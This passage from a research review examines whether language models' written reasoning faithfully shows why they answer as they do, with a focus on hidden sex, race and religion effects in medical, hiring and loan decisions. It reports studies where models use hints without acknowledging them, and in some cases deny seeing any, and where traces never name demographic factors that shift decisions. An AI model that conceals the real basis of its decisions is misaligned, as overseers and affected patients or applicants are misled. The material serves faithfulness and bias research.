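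Results that show the direction of a difference are more informative, and the differences are mostly small. Explanations for racial minorities averaged two words shorter than those for White people, a difference that was not significant. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but that comparison used only eight scenarios.

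Some of the differences in length may be a technical artifact. Qwen3 32B had by far the largest average difference, at 74 words compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens and deleted Qwen's private reasoning before measuring the rest. If the reasoning had used up most of the limit, very little explanation would have been left. This could also have affected the average for women and men.

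Because the decision was fixed in advance, the models were justifying someone else's choice. The results therefore show how they write explanations, not how they reach a conclusion. The measures also mostly concern style, apart from an estimate of how many distinct reasons each text gave. An explanation that cited a man's asbestos exposure and one that cited a woman's smoking could have the same length, tone and number of reasons.

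## Does the written reasoning show why the model gave its answer?

The models in Veldanda's study wrote justifications for decisions that the prompt had fixed in advance. A model may also settle on its own answer first and then find reasons for it as it writes. If so, its written reasoning does not accurately show what produced the answer, which limits what anyone can conclude from comparing two pieces of written reasoning.

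Suppose a model recommends a CT scan for every older smoker with a new shadow on the lung, then adds whatever reasons fit the case. Its written reasoning might cite shipyard work when the patient is "he" and smoking when the patient is "she", although the same process chose the scan both times. A model can also give a woman's symptoms less weight than a man's while writing almost the same reasoning for both, and neither text would reveal the difference.

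The trace comes before the answer, but the answer may not depend on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. To test for this, the researchers cut a trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after ten, the last eight probably made no difference. Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, just as a doctor who recognizes a rash at a glance can explain afterward what gave it away. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes another kind of failure, in which the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

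### Influences that the trace leaves out

The best-known early evidence is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts to nudge models toward a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the cues. On questions about social groups, models gave answers in line with stereotypes and justified them with other reasons.

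Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. The study gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. When a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses, so a user who sees only the response would usually not learn about the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint but wrote that they saw none.

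These rates depend on how the cases are classified. According to Young, three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a model might get an idea from the hint, check it properly and report only the check. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the opposite view.

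Hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar pattern in ordinary questions. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, where a consistent model would say yes to one and no to the other. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 99% of runs when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, but it wrongly said no in 63% of runs when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river.

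The model gave different reasons when the question changed. In one trace it compared hemispheres, and in the other it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. The same process may have produced both arguments, because a general leaning toward "no" would explain both answers.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a wider leaning toward yes or no on similar questions. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers have not ruled out the innocent explanation that the wording affects which facts a model recalls and those facts then determine the answer. As evidence against it, they found that they could partly read the leaning from the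 models' internal states before the reasoning began.

### Do biased answers come with biased traces?

If traces were faithful, a stereotyped answer should usually come with stereotyped reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five small open models and BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about people from different social groups. The correct choice is often "not enough information". The researchers labeled each explanation and answer as biased or unbiased, then calculated the correlation between the two labels.

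The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 for every model in all 11 bias categories. It ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and socioeconomic status. For religion and sexual orientation, most correlations were not statistically significant. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that models that give biased answers do not always produce biased reasoning.

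The labels are a weak point because another model, Llama 3 70B, decided which explanations were biased, and nobody checked its decisions against human readers. Labeling errors usually lower a correlation. If Llama's labels had a correlation of 0.7 with those of a careful reader, the study could hardly have found a correlation above 0.7, however closely the reasoning matched the answers. The researchers also counted every wrong answer as biased, even when the model chose "not enough information" when the text identified the person.

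The order of the text may matter more. The prompt asked for an "answer" and then an "explanation", so the models probably wrote their reasons after answering, too late for those reasons to affect the answer. In another experiment, the researchers put a model's own explanations into the prompt before it answered. Biased explanations made the answers worse and unbiased ones generally improved them, so written reasoning can influence an answer that follows it. But explanations often name the answer they support, which may account for some of the effect.

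*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these problems. Its models reasoned before answering, and the researchers compared their judge model with human annotators on about 100 traces. They counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype in the question, which happened in 0.72% of the 125,487 responses from two Qwen3 models that they used to look for warning signs.

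The strongest predictor of a biased answer was overthinking, defined as repeated second-guessing or returning to the same options more than three times. Unsupported assumptions about a group were not a significant predictor overall, although they mattered more in questions that gave too little information. When overthinking occurred together with group assumptions or outside claims about a group, up to 30% of the answers were biased, more than 40 times the usual rate.

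Ramineni and colleagues do not claim that the traces are faithful. A confusing question could cause both the second-guessing and the biased answer. Their results still suggest that studies comparing traces about men and women should check for second-guessing as well as stereotypes, because looking only for stereotypes could miss more frequent second-guessing in traces about women.

Coherent reasoning is also weak evidence that an answer is unbiased. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) labeled 257 reasoning traces from gender-bias questions by hand and trained classifiers to label 27,308 more. Logically sound reasoning was about equally common whether the model ended with a gendered answer or with "cannot be determined".

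### Race and sex can change a decision without appearing in the trace

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, such as names. With a simple prompt and a warning against discrimination, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

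Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations by keyword and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or sex. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. None of those reasoning traces acknowledged race or sex. Some of the 63 decisions might have changed on a rerun with the same signal, in which case there was nothing to acknowledge. But random variation is unlikely to explain interview rates that were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates.

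Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automated search for influences that a model's written reasoning rarely cites, and applied it to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They call an influence unverbalized if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, five of the seven models had an unverbalized preference for women. The shifts in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. In all three tasks, every unverbalized effect of sex favored women and every unverbalized effect of race favored minorities.

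Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one trace, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem; in the other, it treated the same ratio as a minor concern next to the applicant's good credit. Comparing the traces would reveal this shift in emphasis, as in many of MedEqualQA's labeled pairs, but neither identifies religion as the cause. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

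Disclosure rates vary by model. One concept related to race appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a mention does not show that race affected the decision. In some loan cases, Grok's response noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the test still counts as disclosure.

The researchers also tested their method on planted biases by instructing a Gemma model to favor certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly.

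### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

A trace can also support the right answer when the response gives a wrong one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times with doubt, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions, but no new evidence. A judge model read each trace and recorded the answer that the trace reached.

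When Qwen first abandoned a correct answer, its trace still reached the correct one about half the time (50.7% on a general-knowledge test and 50.0% on MMLU-Pro). In one case, Qwen concluded in its trace that option C was right, then answered D. With Qwen's reasoning mode off, this kind of mismatch occurred only 13% to 15% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the separate reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer.

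That comparison makes reasoning look worse than it was. On the general-knowledge test, Qwen lost 12.0% of its correct answers with reasoning on and 30.1% with it off. Multiplying each figure by the share of traces that were still right gives a mismatch on about 6% of questions with reasoning on and 4% with it off. The other losses, where the trace no longer reached the right answer, were about 6% with reasoning on and 26% with it off. Reasoning mainly prevented those losses, so mismatches made up a larger share of the losses that remained.

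The study did not test demographic edits, and its results for other models rest on small samples. But anyone comparing traces could adopt its practice of recording both the final answer and the answer each trace supports. Otherwise, a pair may count as "same answer, different reasoning" when one trace argues for another option.

### Identity inside the model

With an open model, researchers can look for the influence of identity in the internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Robbani found that swapping identities barely changed Mistral-7B's predictions of survey answers, and also examined how the model represents 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how differently real Americans in those groups had answered surveys and how far apart the model's activations for them were.

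The distances inside the model often matched those in the survey data. The best locations inside the model had a rank correlation with the surveys of up to 0.63, after correction for searching more than 1,000 locations. The match was weaker for most groups defined partly by race. Robbani then replaced the activations for one group with those for another and checked whether the predicted answers changed. The clearest effect was for a type of identity whose internal distances matched the surveys relatively poorly. The type with the best match showed no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

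A model can therefore hold detailed information about identity that has little effect on its answers, so finding a patient's sex in a model's activations is not enough to establish that sex influenced the answer. The experiment involved one older model that predicted survey responses and wrote no reasoning traces, so it does not show how identity affects a diagnosis.

Changing a model's activations and seeing its decision change is stronger evidence of why it gave its answer than its written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found directions corresponding to race and sex in the activations of four open models, then moved the activations for every résumé to the midpoint between the groups. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, while general performance declined only slightly. This suggests that the models' representations of race and sex had helped cause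 the gap. However, the explanations that never mentioned race or sex came from commercial models, so the study did not show both results in the same model.

### Explanations that help predict behavior

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's decision about a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

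gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

The gain was roughly nine-tenths as large when the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, it was 31.7% with another model's explanation and 35.9% with the model's own. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own decisions. The rest of the gain could come from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer.

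Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

Misleading explanations were not especially tied to protected characteristics. On an income-prediction task, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. The researchers conclude that such explanations mostly reflect difficulty in describing complex decisions, not an attempt to hide social bias.

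These results are compatible with the hiring studies. Suppose a model decides mainly on work experience, but a woman's name raises the interview rate by 4 percentage points and never turns an interview into a rejection. An observer who predicts the model's decisions from experience alone will be wrong because of the name in about 4 of 100 cases. An explanation can therefore predict most individual decisions and still omit a consistent preference for one group.

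### What a comparison of traces can establish

Comparing traces shows differences in the text people will read. For example, traces about women might omit workplace exposures more often than traces about men. That finding would hold whatever process produced the answers, but a claim about the process itself would need further evidence.

Keeping only correct answers, as Sun and colleagues did in their comparison of languages, does not ensure that the written reasoning is faithful to how the model reached them. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how faithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. Less faithful reasoning did tend to come with more uncertainty, and small edits change uncertain answers most easily.

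A more direct test is to remove a fact from the vignette and check whether the answer changes. Suppose two models both cite the shipyard for "he" and only the cigarettes for "she". The invented figures below show how often each would choose a CT scan over many runs:

| | "He", with shipyard | "He", without shipyard | "She", with shipyard | "She", without shipyard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
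| Model E | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |

In Model D, the shipyard matters equally for both patients, so the "she" trace omits a factor that influenced the answer. In Model E, the shipyard affects the decision only for the man, and both traces are accurate on this point. The two models would produce identical original answers and traces.

Researchers can also change the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a trace and observes how the model continues. If the model gives the same answer after researchers replace "asbestos exposure" with a false statement, it probably did not depend on that step. According to the paper, the trace's influence varies with task difficulty. Karvonen and Marks similarly suggest that a trace may be more informative when a model needs the steps to find the answer than in résumé screening, where it can easily produce a plausible reason for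 either decision.

Researchers can test any model by removing a fact from the vignette. Editing the reasoning trace requires control over the text the model continues from, and editing the activations requires the model's weights. For flagship models that return only a summary of their reasoning, changing the vignette is the main test available to outsiders.

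## When does a different justification matter if the answer is the same?

If a patient's sex changes a model's reasoning, the change harms the patient only if someone reads the reasoning and acts differently because of it. In the shipyard case, both patients get the CT scan, so any unequal treatment would come from how the doctor uses the reasoning. A doctor who reads the "he" trace may mention asbestos on the scan request, so that the radiologist looks for pleural plaques, and may tell the patient about compensation for work-related disease. The "she" trace gives a doctor no reason to do either.

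The argument for concern has three premises:

1. People read a model's explanations and act on them.
2. An explanation can contain a stereotype, omit a risk or sound less certain while the answer stays the same.
3. Later decisions depend on the explanation as well as the answer.

If all three hold, two people can get the same answer and unequal treatment, which is bias if it consistently favors one group.

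The second premise has the most support so far. GPT-4o mini flagged stereotypes in many explanations whose answers had not changed, although no clinician checked those flags. The other two premises are about readers, and the studies of demographic edits included no readers.

### Do readers act on explanations?

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how people view model-supported diagnosis, concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. In one example, a model suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, although a weak heart may not tolerate that much fluid.

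It is less clear how doctors use the reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some had no help, and the rest saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

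Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no help, and 7.2 points more often than those with the plain diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, against 75% for the plain diagnosis), so better advice might explain part of the gain. When Spitzer and colleagues used a regression to adjust for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where the formats differed most.

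One comparison comes close to the question of different reasons for the same answer. Sometimes GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation. The table shows how often radiologists' own diagnoses matched GPT-4's when its diagnosis was right:

| Format of the advice | Explanation also right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% |
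| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% |

With step-by-step explanations, faulty reasoning did not make radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. In the other formats, agreement was 9 to 13 points lower when the explanation was wrong. The correct and incorrect explanations came with different cases, so the gaps might reflect how hard the cases were. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the correctness of an explanation had a limited effect.

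The experiment also ended with the diagnosis. It shows that a doctor may accept the CT scan whichever reason the model gives, but it doesn't show what the doctor writes on the request or tells the patient.

Ghosh and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to a language model did not make doctors' diagnoses more accurate. If doctors sometimes ignore a model's output altogether, differences in its reasoning will matter less.

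### Can wording change the next decision?

The clearest evidence that a different justification might matter, even when the answer is the same, comes from text written by people. In an experiment at a US medical center, medical students and residents read one of two chart notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease in the emergency department with severe pain. The medical facts were the same in both notes, but in one he "refuses" his oxygen mask and in the other he is not tolerating it.

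*Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019) gives the correct figures for the experiment. Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient, scoring 20.3 against 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35. Residents who read it also treated his pain less aggressively, scoring 4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7.

In that experiment, a change of wording led to worse pain treatment for the same medical facts. But the stigmatizing language was concentrated, with about 20 differences between the notes. Reasoning traces tend to be blander, and few of the differences Ghosh and colleagues labeled were in tone.

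Real hospital notes can also use such language more often for one group than another. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatizing language about diabetes, substance use disorder or chronic pain in one in 40 admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients.

The closest experiment on AI advice is in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of crisis hotline calls about men in a mental health emergency, and asked whether to send medical help or the police. They assigned each man's race and religion at random. Some participants also saw advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American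 and Muslim men.

The same model advice appeared either as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a flag for risk of violence. In the flag version, no flag appeared if the advice was to call for medical help.

| Clinicians' odds of calling the police | No AI advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
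| Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

An odds ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Only the two figures for recommendations differ significantly from 1, and the participants without clinical training showed the same pattern. The phrasing of the advice determined whether the model's bias affected the people in crisis.

This weakens the objection that tone never matters, but it does not show that different reasons for the same answer cause harm, because the biased model gave different answers for different men. Suppose a model recommends a referral for a man but only lists one as an option for a woman with the same symptoms. A test of final answers might count the two as equal, but Adam and colleagues' results suggest that doctors would follow the first more often. A difference in tone within a trace, such as "clearly" instead of "probably", is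 much smaller than the difference between a recommendation and a flag.

The effect could also continue after people stop receiving the advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors without it. However, these experiments also used biased recommendations, not biased reasons for a sound recommendation.

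Ghosh and colleagues write that the shifts they found "may cascade into inequitable care", but no clinician in their study made a decision after reading a trace, and the study has no data on treatment. Researchers could test this by giving doctors either the "he" trace or the "she" trace, each with the same answer, and asking for their next decision.

### When a difference is harmless

Many sound arguments can lead to the same answer, and whether the difference between them matters depends partly on what the reader wants the explanation for. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model chose option J in both English and Chinese on a multiple-choice question about why seeds lie dormant. The English trace began eliminating options almost immediately, while the Chinese trace first explained how dormancy works and which environmental signals end it. The step-level similarity between the traces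 was only 0.384, but neither argument was wrong. Either trace would work equally well for someone checking the answer, but a student trying to understand dormancy would learn more from the Chinese one.

When a model reasons differently about a man and a woman, the difference may also be ordinary variation. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) converted models' diagnostic traces into graphs of symptoms, diagnoses and evidence, and looked for something like a doctor's diagnostic schema, a habitual way of approaching clinically similar cases. It found no evidence of one, although the models diagnosed well.

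A change in order is often harmless too, but less so in a list of possible diagnoses. In the radiology experiment, when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses agreed with the first one 80% of the time. Those who saw a wrong step-by-step explanation agreed with its diagnosis only 30% of the time, though that figure is based on four cases. So if a list puts anxiety first for a woman and heart disease first for a man, the order could matter a lot.

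Identical reasoning can be a mistake when sex, age or ancestry is medically relevant, which is the strongest objection to treating every difference in reasoning as a problem.

### One patient, two questions

An exam question in *Beyond Accuracy* shows a case where sex should make no difference. A 35-year-old man is short of breath after a 10-hour flight, and his doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They start heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing. He weighs 50 kg. The question supplies the drug's volume of distribution (60 mL per kg of body weight) and the target concentration in the blood (0.5 units per mL), and asks for the first dose:

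60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

Nothing here depends on sex, so the reasoning for a 50-kg woman should be the same. The steps could still differ harmlessly. One trace might calculate a volume of 3,000 mL and multiply it by 0.5, while another might calculate a dose of 30 units per kg and multiply it by 50. Suppose, however, that the "she" trace reached 1,500 units but included the claim that women generally need less heparin. The answer would be right, but a doctor who believed the claim might give the next woman too little.

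Now suppose the question asks what to do immediately, and the right answer for both patients is to start heparin. Here the reasoning should change with sex. Pregnancy and contraceptives that contain estrogen raise the risk of clots, so a doctor would want to ask a 35-year-old woman about both. Heparin does not cross the placenta, so it would still be right if she were pregnant, but warfarin, a common drug for longer treatment, can harm a fetus. A trace for the woman that copied the man's word for word would omit this risk, which affects her next prescription.

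A similarity score would wrongly favor the copied trace, giving it a 1 and the better trace less. Sun and colleagues warn against using their scores as a training target because developers could make traces agree without improving the reasoning. An auditor therefore needs to decide in advance, with a clinician's help, which facts should affect the reasoning in each vignette.

### What the multilingual study adds

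Sun and colleagues asked their annotators whether each difference would change a reviewer's conclusion. They allowed only yes or no because a finer scale would have given less stable results with so few pairs, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports the answers. The published ratings show that readers notice differences in reasoning, but not whether those differences would change their conclusions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown harm to verification, comprehension or safety, and that showing it would take a study with human readers.

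The researchers did find a possible use for low similarity. When a model gives the same wrong answer twice, a test of answer agreement cannot detect the error. Among 11,401 English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs with matching answers, 225 (2%) had the same wrong answer. The researchers ranked the pairs by step-level similarity within each combination of model, benchmark and language pair. The least similar quarter contained 44.0% of the shared errors, compared with 28.9% when pairs were ranked by whole-text similarity and an expected 25% for a random quarter.

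A reviewer who read the least similar quarter of pairs, about 2,850, would find 99 errors, or one in every 29 pairs, compared with one in every 51 when reading at random. This could help someone with limited time decide what to read first, but more than 96% of the pairs in that quarter are correct.

Most of the link between low similarity and error comes from question difficulty. A random pair that shares a correct answer has higher step-level similarity than a random pair that shares a wrong answer about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no link. Comparing only questions that equal numbers of languages answered correctly reduces this to about 54%, and also matching the benchmark reduces it to 51%. Sun and colleagues consider the adjusted figures a lower bound, because matching on difficulty also removes part of the signal they were testing.

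All 225 errors come from questions that were answered correctly in at least two other languages, so comparing answers across the seven languages would have exposed them. Errors that occur in every language are harder to catch. When Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its mistake about the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in all seven languages, its traces had an average step-level similarity of 0.756, above the benchmark's average of 0.598. A reviewer who started with the least similar pairs would probably have reached that mistake late or not at all.

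Nobody has run the same analysis on "he" and "she" traces. If the pattern holds there too, a doctor might reasonably recheck a case with a low similarity score, whatever the patient's sex.

### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions mostly concern the explanation that one person receives. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders that reject a credit application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

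None of these provisions requires anyone to compare the explanations two people receive. Regulation B requires reasons only when a lender takes an adverse action, so two approved applicants would not have to be given any. The EU data protection rule usually would not cover a doctor who reads a model's advice and then decides, because a person made the decision.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and a model's written reasoning may not describe them accurately. In the pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. A lender that copied its reasons from what the model wrote would have told the applicant about the debt but not about religion.
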